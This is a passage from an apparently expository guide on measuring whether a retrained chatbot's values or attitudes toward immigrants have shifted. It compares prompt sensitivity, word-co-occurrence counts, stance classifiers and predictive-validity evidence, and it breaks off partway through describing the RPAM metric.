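Prompts can also change the values that a model expresses, even when they seem to have nothing to do with values. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave an early version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten personal values and one on six cultural values. They varied the context in three ways:

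- The model first chatted about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes with another model that played a human user.
- The question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a genre of music, such as jazz or gospel.
- The question appeared in a different format, such as Python code, C++ code or a configuration file.

The conversations and the formats each produced statistically significant changes in all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. The music paragraphs changed four of the six cultural values and every personal value except power. Asking in C++ instead of in a chat lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction. Kovač and colleagues report that the changes were often larger than the ones psychologists have found in people over years of early adulthood.

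The repetitions in these tests were 50 random orderings of the answer options, so the tests show that these particular contexts gave different scores, but not how far a typical context would move the scores. The model is also long out of date. A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), found that stability varied between model families, with Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models more stable than Llama 2 and Phi.

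### Results from newer models

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much of this instability remains. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models chose between treatments in medical cases that involved a conflict of values. Paraphrasing a case changed the decision less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the same case. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found that decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable across five versions of the prompt, while questionnaire scores were moderately sensitive to wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for features such as a hotel room's view, and how much these estimates varied across paraphrases depended largely on the model.

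Nguyen and Ahmad found much less stability. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over repeated runs to the standard deviation over the 30 wordings, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so the noise was often larger than the differences the survey was meant to detect. Adding the two standard deviations somewhat overstates the combined noise, and most of the models were small. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model, also changed its rating of the justifiability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually only slightly on the ten-point scale.

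The type of change to the prompt explains part of the disagreement. Trhlik and colleagues compared three types by having Llama 3.3 70B choose which of two countries was, for example, "cooler" or more democratic. Changing the task, such as from a news article to a video script, significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance alone would produce. A developer who tests only paraphrases can therefore mistake a result that depends on the task for a robust one. Greater capability did not reduce sensitivity to the task, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

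Most of these studies use ratings or forced choices, whereas word counts use free text. Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write 2,500 texts each on 100 topics, and scored them for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings changed from task to task, but these changes may mean little because the models differed so slightly. The median difference from the baseline was only 0.3 percentage points.

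### Measuring on the wrong text

The text used for a measurement can determine whether a bias score is related to a model's behaviour. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on data altered to reduce gender bias, for example by removing words such as "he" and "she". They gave each model one score for how easily a program could extract gender from its internal representations and another for gender bias in its predictions.

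When both scores came from the biographies, one score accounted for about 57% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.567). Orgad and Belinkov then measured the internal score on Winobias, a set of sentences written to test whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations. The r² fell to 0.025, although the models and formula were the same.

The mix of examples mattered too. In the original biographies, the gender gap in precision (how often a predicted occupation was correct) correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in each occupation. In a test set from the same collection with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, the correlation for the same model was −0.89, so its bias appeared to reverse.

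These were small models with one task, and the internal score was not a word count, so the figures don't apply to chatbots. But the same problem could easily affect co-occurrence measures. Even very precise counts from school essays about immigration may be a poor guide to how a chatbot will treat immigrants in letters to landlords.

### Prompting compared with training

To detect a value shift caused by retraining, it helps to know how large the effects of prompts are by comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, provide figures for two small models. They scored each model on Schwartz's ten values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported how far prompting and two kinds of training moved each score. These are the averages over the ten values:

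| | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Prompting moved Qwen's scores more than preference optimisation did for eight of the ten values. This does not show that prompts in general matter about as much as training, because the prompts tested were more than innocuous rewordings. They described economic pressure, social norms, risks to the community or a position in a hierarchy, at increasing levels of intensity, and Zhang and colleagues also used prompts designed to push a value towards a target. The training was deliberate as well, so it may have moved values further than an ordinary update would.

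The figures are also uncertain. The paper defines the effect of prompting both as a simple difference from the baseline and as a sum over the four kinds of pressure, and the sum would make prompting look stronger. All shifts are absolute values without margins of error, so random noise counts as movement. In a check on a second dataset, the results for preference optimisation match the original ones to three decimal places for all 20 combinations of model and value, so they are not independent confirmation. The link between questions and values is doubtful in places. Five AI models assigned the survey questions to Schwartz's values, and all five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity.

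A prompt designed to shift a model's expressed values can shift them about as far as training designed to do so. If the old and new chatbots answered different prompts, a developer could not separate the effects of retraining from those of the prompts.

### What prompt dependence shows

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Kovač and colleagues argue that a model should be treated as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual with values of its own. In their view, a context can bring out any of these perspectives, so a score from one context is a poor guide to scores in others. If they are right, there may be no such thing as "the chatbot's attitude to immigrants" for any set of prompts to measure.

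The alternative is to define a disposition as a pattern across situations. A doctor who is blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients may have a consistent manner, but nobody could discover it by watching the doctor only in the operating theatre. Zhang and colleagues similarly define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across diverse contexts, and they interpret their results as fluctuation around a fixed core.

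An average over situations is meaningful beyond the prompts that produced it only if a model's behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in new ones. Trhlik and colleagues found that this held for models' overall rankings but not for finer details. When models ranked 50 outcomes, ranging from saved lives to sums of money, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another was typically about 2.5 times as high in one task as in another.

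Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *GYROval*. They tested 20 models on 224 scenarios covering every combination of seven topics, four roles for the model and eight aspects of cultural values. The models kept roughly the same order across topics, roles and languages, although their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The stable order is weaker evidence about the models' values than it seems, because the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it. A model that habitually chose the second option would therefore rank high across topics, roles and languages, whatever its values.

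On balance, the evidence suggests that a model's broad preferences are stable across situations but their details vary. A preference for saving lives over receiving money seems to hold in almost every situation. A rise from 5% to 8% in how often one word appears near another is a much finer distinction, and the developer would need to show that it appears across situations before calling it a change in disposition.

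### Choosing the prompts

If values exist only relative to a context, the developer should test the chatbot in the contexts where people will use it, report the results for each context separately, and make no claims about other contexts. If a disposition is a pattern across situations, the developer should define a range of situations and sample from it. On either view, the developer should not rely on a single convenient set of questions.

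A single average can mislead under either approach, because the size of the measured shift depends on how many questions the developer wrote about each topic. Suppose that half of the 400 mentions of "immigrant" come from answers to questions about public spending and half from other answers. In the spending answers, 9% of the mentions have "burden" nearby before retraining and 15% afterwards. In the other answers, the figure stays at 1%. The overall rate rises from 5% to 8%. If only a tenth of the mentions had come from spending answers, the overall rate for the same two chatbots would have risen from 1.8% to 2.4%.

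A developer can define the range by listing topics (such as health, housing and crime) and tasks (such as answering a question, summarising a report and drafting a letter), then writing several prompts for each combination. Didenko and colleagues built their scenarios similarly. Prompts within a combination should differ only in wording. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content and answer format, because otherwise they may not measure the same thing. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the prompts in advance and reporting at least one alternative.

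The variation across situations is worth examining separately from the average, because retraining could leave a chatbot's average unchanged while making it kinder in conversation and harsher in official letters. In *GYROval*, some models' answers changed up to 6.5 times as much with their role as other models' answers did.

### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing, can separate these effects. It extends the earlier split between prompts and answers to other sources of variation, such as situations, and predicts how precise a different study design would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate answers from language learners. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly treats its prompts as a sample from a larger set of possible prompts.

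For the chatbot, the quantity of interest is the change between versions. With the same prompts for both, each prompt gives an observed change with four parts:

observed change = average change + effect of the situation + effect of the prompt + sampling noise

The situation and prompt effects measure how far the change in one situation, or for one prompt within it, departs from the average. If the developer tests *s* situations, with *p* prompts in each and *a* answers per prompt from each version, the variance of the estimated average change is

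σ²(situation) ÷ *s* + σ²(prompt) ÷ (*s* × *p*) + σ²(noise) ÷ (*s* × *p* × *a*)

As before, more answers reduce only the last term. Suppose that every answer mentions immigrants once, and that the standard deviations are 4 percentage points for situations, 10 for prompts and 30 for noise:

| Situations | Prompts in each | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 2.0 |
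| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1.1 |

Collecting ten times as many answers barely reduces the error, but spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 50 situations nearly halves it. A rise of 3 points would be statistically significant only in the last design. Similarly, Didenko and colleagues cite a real analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

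If the developer wants to generalise to untested situations, the five tested situations are a sample and the situation term stays in the formula. If those five are the only uses that matter, they are a fixed set and the term drops out, but the conclusion then applies only to them. The two versions are also fixed, since the developer is asking about these particular chatbots. To estimate all three variances, the developer needs at least two situations, two prompts in each situation and two answers to each prompt from each version. With only one answer per prompt, the developer can't separate the effect of the prompt from sampling noise.

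## Wording, attitude and stance

Suppose a larger sample confirms that 8% of mentions of "immigrant" now have "burden" nearby, up from 5%. Suppose also that the rise appears across many situations and none of the prompts contains "burden". The retrained chatbot then does pair the two words more often, but its attitude toward immigrants may be no more negative, because the pair can occur in an accusation, a rebuttal or a summary of someone else's speech.

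### Semantic prosody

Linguists have argued about whether a word's collocates carry an attitude since 1993, when Bill Louw started the debate with the term "semantic prosody". His idea was that a neutral word takes on a good or bad colouring from the words it habitually appears with (Oxford University Press blog, 2023). *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century* (Louw and Chateau, 2010) describes this colouring as a consistent "aura of meaning" that comes from the collocates as a group.

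*Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined* (Bednarek, 2008) collects the standard examples. "Utterly" and "perfectly" can both mean "completely", but "utterly" tends to go with bad things and "perfectly" with good ones. Michael Stubbs found in 1995 that "cause" mostly occurs with words for unpleasant things, as in "cause of death" and "cause of the trouble". Stubbs's *On inference theories and code theories* proposes studying English terms for groups of people, such as "teenager" and "senior citizen", through their most frequent collocates, which is much like counting the words around "immigrant".

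Louw's most striking evidence comes from exceptions to normal usage. A speaker praising the University of Zimbabwe called its many links with British institutions "symptomatic of" its high reputation, though people normally use the phrase for something bad. Louw took the clash as a sign that the speaker privately believed the university badly needed British help. If Louw is right, word choice can reveal an attitude that the speaker never states.

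Louw read one sentence closely and compared it with the ordinary use of a phrase, which is very different from counting words. Bednarek adds that a clash between the two suggests irony or a hidden attitude only if the phrase has a very strong tendency to occur with one kind of word, and sometimes not even then. The attitude may also belong to someone other than the writer. In an example from the linguist Susan Hunston, a careers teacher "tried to condemn her to a life of nursery nursing". The word "condemn" conveys how the woman in the story saw that career, and the writer may not share her view. A chatbot that summarises an anti-immigration speech will likewise reproduce the speaker's word pairs.

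Whitsitt rejected Louw's concept of semantic prosody in 2005, calling it and the arguments for it unconvincing. By then linguists were using the term in at least three senses and rarely discussing the differences. Some used it for a pattern in a word's collocates, others for an attitude that the word itself implies, and John Sinclair for the purpose that a whole phrase serves in a conversation or text. A word's collocates don't always match the attitude it implies. "Relieve" and "cure" often occur with words for pain and disease, but neither sounds unpleasant.

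Hunston's objections are more limited. Linguists often go beyond observing a pattern across many texts and use it to explain or predict how a reader will react to one particular text. Hunston also warns about studying attitudes through short excerpts from highly opinionated writing. Answers to questions about immigration often fit that description.

Researchers also have to decide which collocates are negative, and Dilts and Newman (2006), in *A note on quantifying "good" and "bad" prosodies*, observe that they usually rely on their own understanding of the contexts. Stubbs concluded that "intellectuals" had many negative collocates, including "activists", "leftwing", "liberal", "students" and "young", because many circles would take them negatively. Bednarek replies that other readers would take several of them as compliments.

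The type of text also affects which words occur together. In a general collection of English, "responsibility for" goes with bombings, murders and kidnappings, because terrorist groups claim responsibility for attacks. In a collection of business English, it goes with budgets, products and decisions. This difference is not evidence that business writers view responsibility more positively.

Even if Louw is right, a prosody belongs to the language that speakers share. People of every political opinion write "cause" near "trouble", so we learn little about any one of them from the pair. The theory better supports the worry that a chatbot's wording could affect its readers. Bednarek quotes the linguist Michael Hoey's view that a word carries the "cumulative effects" of a person's encounters with it. Someone who often reads "burden" next to "immigrant" might come to hear something bad in "immigrant",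 whatever the chatbot meant by it. That possibility is a good reason to measure how often the pair occurs, but the frequency is weak evidence of the chatbot's own attitude.

### Same words, opposite stances

Researchers can test whether word co-occurrence indicates attitude by writing some sentences that share the counted words but differ in stance, and others that share a stance but not the counted words.

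| Sentence | Pairs counted | Position on the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are a burden. | 1 | makes it |
| It is false that immigrants are a burden. | 1 | rejects it |
| Some voters call immigrants a burden. | 1 | reports it |
| Are immigrants a burden? | 1 | asks about it |
| Newcomers take out more than they pay in. | 0 | makes it |

A measure of attitude should separate the first sentence from the second and put the first and last close together. A window count instead puts the first two close together and separates the first from the last. A better formula still can't separate the first two sentences. PMI, the odds ratio and log-likelihood all start from the same count, and adding "it is false that" changes neither the counted words nor the distance between them.

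The developer could leave out pairs that have a word such as "not", "false" or "myth" nearby. This would remove many rebuttals, but also some accusations, such as "Nobody can deny that immigrants are a burden" and "Immigrants are not the only burden on hospitals". It would also miss rebuttals that come a sentence later, outside any reasonable window, as in "Many people see immigrants as a burden. The evidence points the other way."

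Models can write answers that share wording but differ in stance. For one experiment, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer thousands of prompts twice, instructing it once to support a position and once to oppose it. When asked about the main debates over reproductive rights in the United States, the model began both answers with the same 19 words about the legality and accessibility of abortion. The stances appear only later, when one answer sides with pro-choice advocates and the other presents the case for protecting the unborn.

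A developer can find out how far this affects a real count by reading the passages. Here is one way in which the 20 pairs before retraining and the 32 afterwards might divide:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the accusation | 12 | 8 |
| Rejects it | 4 | 16 |
| Reports it without comment | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 32 |

The total has risen by 60%, yet the new version accuses immigrants less often. If the 400 mentions in each set were independent, chance could easily explain the fall from 12 accusations to 8, but it would be an unlikely explanation for the rise from 4 rebuttals to 16. The best-supported finding would then be that the new version rebuts the accusation more often, which is nearly the opposite of what one might infer from the total. The new version does bring up the accusation more often, and some users might reasonably object to that, but it would be wrong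 to call it hostility.

### Same stance, different words

The last sentence in the first table shares no words with "Immigrants are a burden". Adding "newcomer" to the group names and "drain" to the attribute words would not catch it, because its meaning comes from the whole sentence rather than any one word. Those additions would also miss "They should pay their own way", which refers to the group only as "they".

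Training a model to be polite can also reduce how often it uses the counted words. If the people who rate answers dislike blunt language, training will favour "net fiscal cost" over "burden" even when the two answers make the same claim. A developer might then report an improvement in attitude when only the politeness of the wording had changed.

Measures of shared neighbours, such as embeddings, handle synonyms better but can handle opposites worse. In "Immigrants are a burden on the economy" and "Immigrants are a benefit to the economy", "burden" and "benefit" have almost the same neighbours, so an embedding may place the two words close together. A developer who switches to embeddings to pass a test on synonyms may therefore do worse on a test on opposites.

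### How post-training changes vocabulary

These worries matter because models seem to change their vocabulary even when their views stay the same. Juzek and Ward, for example, measured a surge in "nuanced" after post-training. Two studies from 2026 score every word in the text instead of relying on hand-picked words.

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) cut 42,000 medical abstracts in half, all from 2012 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They had models from six families continue the first half, using a base model, which has had only pre-training, and its post-trained version from each family. The original second half showed how a person had continued the same text.

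Juzek and colleagues then took a 50-word excerpt from the same relative position in every continuation and noted which lemmas it contained. Recording only presence or absence prevents one repetitive text from dominating, and the fixed length prevents longer answers from scoring higher. A lemma's prevalence is

prevalence = (excerpts containing the lemma + ½) ÷ (all excerpts + 1)

where the added numbers stabilise the estimates for rare words. The Lexical Alignment Score is a simple difference:

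LAS = prevalence in the model's text − prevalence in the human text

If a word appears in 18% of a model's excerpts and 10% of the human ones, its score is 0.08. A second score, the Triangulated Preference Shift, estimates how much of the overuse arose after pre-training. With P, B and H as the prevalence in the post-trained, base and human texts, it is

TPS = min(P − H, P − B) − max(0, B − H)

A word that appears in 10% of human excerpts, 12% of base-model excerpts and 20% of post-trained-model excerpts gets a score of min(0.10, 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.06.

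The most overused word in the post-trained models was "these", with a LAS of 0.162. "Suggest" scored 0.093, "furthermore" 0.077, "additionally" 0.074 and "crucial" 0.053. The TPS measures how much of this overuse arose after pre-training. It is 0.075 for "furthermore" and 0.052 for "crucial", which is nearly all of their overuse. "Suggest" is missing from the top 20 by TPS because the base models overused it just as much (0.096). Juzek and colleagues checked their results against a published list of 291 words associated with AI and found 240 of them among the overused words.

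Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, applied the second score to the same families. In every family, the overall shift was larger in the post-trained version, by a factor ranging from 1.19 for Llama 3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon 3. Post-training also tended to increase the share of words with French or Latin roots, such as "enhance". Ming and colleagues suggest this may be a move towards a language of prestige, and call for further work to support that reading.

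None of the top words expresses a moral or political view, although medical abstracts leave little room for one. Juzek and colleagues state that they do not study value alignment directly, but their results are a warning to anyone who does. A list of approving words could easily include "crucial" and "role". A chatbot that has started to use the phrase "play a crucial role" more often across topics will then seem more favorable to immigrants, but also to unrelated subjects such as vitamins. PMI corrects for a general rise like this one, but raw counts do not.

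Neither score would give the developer a good measure of value shift. Both depend on absolute differences, so rare words such as "nuanced" and "parasite" would barely affect them. At the rate that Juzek and Ward found after post-training, "nuanced" would appear in about 0.26% of 50-word excerpts, so its LAS could not exceed 0.003 even if people never used it.

The TPS also measures excess over human usage rather than change. If post-training raised a word from 4% of excerpts to the human rate of 10%, its TPS would be zero. In the worked example, post-training added 8 points to the base model's 12%. That rise already excludes the base model's 2-point excess over human usage, but the formula subtracts the excess again, giving a score of 6. Despite its name, the score cannot separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of supervised fine-tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge.

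### Why stances can stay the same

The data used for preference optimisation probably explains how wording can change so much without a matching change in stance. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular datasets in which raters had chosen the better of two answers. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs teaches a model how to phrase its answers but little about which side to take.

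Bhatia and colleagues trained models on these datasets and found that stances moved less than they had during supervised fine-tuning. They describe the change as minimal, which is fair for most of their results, but one method raised the supportive share by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate action.

They then built pairs whose two answers took opposite sides. Training a small Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised its support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, and its opposition by 0.46 when the opposing answers were preferred. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, barely changed the model's stance in either direction. Preference optimisation can therefore change stances a great deal, depending on the data and the method, so a shift in vocabulary after this stage could accompany a large change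 in stance or none.

People's vocabulary can shift in a similar way. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of unscripted podcast talk from before and after 2022. Words that chatbots favour, such as "surpass" and "boast", became more common overall, while their synonyms showed no significant change. The study did not measure the speakers' values, and few people would infer a change in values from more frequent use of these words.

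### Matching the vocabulary

In an experiment on animal welfare, a change in vocabulary at first looked like a change in stance. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 100 pairs of short passages for each of ten features of style, with each pair differing in one feature. In one pair for moral vocabulary, the first passage mentions a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and calls neglect "cruelty", while the second mentions a "protocol" and a "contamination risk".

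Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned copies of a model on one side or the other of pairs of passages that differed in features such as moral vocabulary and hedging. They then measured each copy's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none. But the passages with moral words also contained more general animal welfare vocabulary. When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs in which both passages shared nearly all of that vocabulary, the effects almost vanished. The model had become better at predicting words it had just been trained on, which can happen without any change in its views.

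The paper is Compassion Aligned Machine Learning's account of its own work, and it gives the abandoned perplexity test one paragraph with few figures. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected a blog version under its rule against text written with language models. The rejection has no bearing on the data.

The group's main experiment controlled for vocabulary in the test rather than in the training text, and an effect remained. It used 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers that reach opposite conclusions in nearly the same words. For example, both answers to a question about switching to cage-free eggs acknowledge that caged hens suffer, but one concludes that switching is right and the other that the costs outweigh the gains. Brazilek and Dunn compared the average log-probability per token that a model assigned to each answer. A positive difference means a preference for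 the answer that favours animals.

A small Llama model scored 0.77 before fine-tuning, 0.89 after training on the passages with moral vocabulary, and 0.72 after training on their partners. The gap between the two fine-tuned scores was statistically significant over five repetitions. In a larger Mistral model, the gap was 0.07 and only just significant (p = 0.049).

Text full of moral words can shift a model's stance, but the words themselves may not be the cause. The main experiment used the original passages, and passages about a moral duty argue for a position, unlike those about a protocol. Brazilek and Dunn point out that the answers also differed in grammar. Those that favoured animals tended to be plain statements, while the others conceded a point before disagreeing. Training on assertive prose might make plain statements more probable, whatever they assert.

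Matched answers would be a good way to test the chatbot. The developer could write pairs such as "Weighing taxes against services, immigrants are a burden overall" and "Weighing taxes against services, immigrants are no burden overall", and compare the probabilities each version of the chatbot assigns to them. A window count treats the two sentences as identical, but their probabilities can differ. As with any test of probabilities, the result applies only to the prepared sentences.

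### Classifying stances

The usual alternative to counting is to have a person or another model read each answer and label its stance. Bhatia and colleagues selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from those that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots. They sampled five answers to each question from every checkpoint and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels, so an ambiguous answer could count partly towards each.

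This method passes both sentence tests, at least in simple cases. A capable model can distinguish "It is false that immigrants are a burden" from the accusation that they are, and it can recognise the accusation when it is worded differently. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 85% and 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, although two AI models can make the same mistake.

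An 8% error rate can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose for simplicity that every answer either supports or opposes immigration, and the classifier mislabels 8% of each kind. It would then measure a true rise of 10 percentage points in support as 8.4 points. If the error rate differs between versions, the classifier can also show a change where there was none. Suppose true support is 80% in both versions, but the new one writes in a more roundabout way, which raises the error rate to 12%. Measured support would fall from 75.2% to 72.8%. Style can therefore affect the classifier's results, so the developer should check its labels separately for each version.

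The labels can also combine kinds of answer that should be kept separate. "Neutral", for example, covers both answers that weigh the two sides and answers that avoid the question. After training on WildChat, the small Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. If the model learned to do both, its neutral answers are also a mixture.

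The difference matters because Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance. By that definition, a model that learns to refuse has acquired a neutral value, even if it has learned only when to decline. Refusals seldom contain the word "burden", while balanced answers often include it among the objections, so a large drift in stance might raise the count of that word, lower it or leave it unchanged.

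### Where counts are more sensitive

Much of what a chatbot writes takes no stance. In the Spanish stories that Desimone and Alonso Alemany compared, disabled characters became an inspiration while other characters shared laughs. A classifier for whether each story supported disability rights would probably have labeled nearly all of them "neutral" or "support". The pattern appeared only in the wording of many stories taken together. The wording of a chatbot's letters, summaries and job advertisements might differ between immigrants and citizens in the same way.

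Three labels also leave out differences of degree and kind. "Immigrants do the jobs that citizens refuse" and "Immigrants start businesses and raise families here" both support immigration, but they present immigrants very differently. If retraining replaced the second sort of sentence with the first, the stance scores might not change, but the counts of work and family words near "immigrant" would. The GPT-4o labels in particular concern immigration as a topic, and a text can favour a generous immigration policy while talking down to immigrants.

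Counts also take little computation and are easy to repeat, whereas a company can update or withdraw the model used for labelling. But counts are so sensitive to wording that they change just as readily when a model starts using a new word often as when it starts portraying people differently.

The two methods work better together. The developer can use counts to find the passages where the versions differ, then have people or a classifier label each passage by whether it makes the accusation, rejects it or only reports it. The labelers should not know which version produced each passage, and they need a few sentences of context, because a rebuttal may come after the co-occurrence window ends. With 52 passages, two people could do this in an afternoon. This approach would still miss hostile answers that contain none of the counted words, so the developer should also label a random sample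 of answers that mention immigrants but contain none of those words.

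## Whether associations predict what a model does

Suppose the developer has read the passages and confirmed that the retrained chatbot calls immigrants a burden more often than the old one did. People also use chatbots to rank tenants, screen job applicants and summarise asylum claims, where a shift against immigrants could do more harm than in answers to questions about immigration. The developer therefore wants to know whether a stronger association in the chatbot's text predicts worse treatment of immigrants in these tasks.

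### Predictive validity

A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that researchers measure separately. An aptitude test, for example, has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores later do the job better. Here the score would be the strength of an association, such as the one between "immigrant" and "burden", and the outcome would be how the model treats immigrants in some task. Researchers usually report the relationship as a correlation, whose square is the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for. With a correlation of 0.7, the score accounts for about half of the variation, and with a correlation of 0.2, it accounts for 4%.

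The meaning of a correlation depends on what the researchers compare. Some studies compare words within one model to test whether those with the most negative associations also get the most negative treatment. Others compare models to test whether those with the strongest associations treat people most unequally. The developer's narrower question is whether a change in association between two versions of one chatbot comes with a change in treatment.

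Studies look for associations in training text, next-word probabilities, freely generated text or the model's answers to direct questions. These answers need particular care, because a model may state an association when asked about it but never use it otherwise.

### The case for associations

The best argument for predictive validity is based on how models learn. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word mainly from the words nearby. The training text does not label which pairings are facts and which are prejudices, so the model learns both. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that by the time a model has learned enough about co-occurrence to write fluently, it has necessarily absorbed the stereotypes in the same statistics.

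A chatbot's decisions come from the same probabilities as its prose. When it rates a prospective tenant from 1 to 10, that number is the next token, and anything the model has learned about the words in the application can affect the rating. If the model has learned to connect "immigrant" with "burden", that word in the application could lower the rating.

The effect may be small, because the form also lists the applicant's income and references, and post-training may have taught the chatbot to ignore nationality. The argument makes some influence plausible, but only experiments can show whether that influence is large enough to matter.

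### Stereotypes in the training text

Yahia and colleagues tested the link between training text and sentence probabilities. For a pair of sentences that call Italy a country of lazy people or of diligent people, they computed

difference in PMI = PMI("Italy", "lazy") − PMI("Italy", "diligent")

from a large sample of the model's own training text, with a window of 40 words on either side. The subtraction cancels the frequency of "Italy" but keeps the correction for the other two words. Suppose "lazy" occurs 100,000 times and 500 mentions of Italy have it nearby, while "diligent" occurs 20,000 times and 200 mentions of Italy have it nearby. "Lazy" appears near Italy more often, but relative to its overall frequency it does so half as often (0.5% against 1%). The difference is −1 bit, so this text associates Italy with diligence.

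A model might prefer one sentence just because it is shorter or its words are more common. To control for this, the researchers ranked the sentence pairs on both measures, used regression to remove whatever word frequency and sentence length could predict, and correlated what was left. This correlation was absent in untrained models and significant from step 2,000 onwards. It grew while the models were rapidly getting better at predicting the last word of a passage, as the conjecture predicts. It was positive for most types of bias, so no single type was responsible.

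The study shows the size of the correlation only in graphs. Its two test sets have 1,677 and 2,106 sentence pairs, so even a correlation as weak as 0.05 would be statistically significant in either. The result is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence, but it does not show that PMI accurately predicts what a model prefers.

Retraining a model does not change its pre-training text, so PMI in that text cannot predict differences between versions. In this case, the versions differed little. The smallest OLMo 2 model favoured the stereotyped sentence in 59.7% of the pairs in one test set, both at the end of pre-training and after post-training.

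Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of a small Pythia model, all trained on the same text but in different orders and from different random starting values. The overall share of stereotyped choices varied by only 3.94 percentage points between copies, but for stereotypes about physical appearance it varied by 19.44 points, from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs. The standard deviation across copies was 5.9 points, and coin flips would produce about 5.8 with that many pairs. Word pairs in the training text can't explain the differences, whatever their cause, because all ten copies had the same text.

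The researchers also tried a test closer to behaviour. One question describes a conversation between a janitor and a scientist and asks which of them failed classes in high school. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Bias scores on this test were often close to zero, even for models that favoured stereotypes in the sentence pairs. But the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose a particular answer letter whatever the question. Because each letter is the stereotyped answer about equally often, this tendency alone pushes the score towards zero. An association can therefore seem not to predict behaviour when the real problem is that the test measures behaviour poorly.

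### Word order

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) tested whether PMI could explain a grammatical preference. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". One proposed explanation is that people keep closely associated words together. "Fluffy" is more strongly associated with "dogs" than "two" is, so it goes next to the noun.

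To test whether models learn the same preference, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld broke up every phrase of this kind in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, so that "two fluffy dogs" became "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". They then trained small models (52 to 350 million parameters) on the altered text. Although the models had never seen such a phrase, they gave the usual order a higher probability in 70 to 76% of the test sentences.

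On average, PMI fits the explanation well. In the training text, its mean was 3.24 for adjectives and their nouns, 2.59 for numbers and 0.82 for words such as "this" and "these". English places them in the same order, counting outwards from the noun. In individual sentences, however, PMI agreed with the models' choices only 52.2 to 54.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between PMI and the strength of the preference was slightly negative. Always predicting the usual order would have been right 70 to 76% of the time.

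This does not contradict the finding about stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues tested whether models favour pairings common in their training text, while the word-order experiment tested phrases of a kind the models had never seen, so they had to rely on something more abstract. The models were also tiny, and results about grammar may not apply to prejudice. But the experiment shows that an average pattern in PMI can match an average pattern in a model's preferences without explaining it. Likewise, a chatbot might, on average, pair immigrants with negative words and give them lower ratings without the pairings causing the ratings.

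### The Relative Probability Association Metric

The strongest result in favour of associations comes from next-word probabilities. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, introduced the Relative Probability Association Metric, which works in four steps:

1. Choose a target word, such as "immigrant", and a list of attribute words, such as "burden", "strain", "asset" and "benefit".
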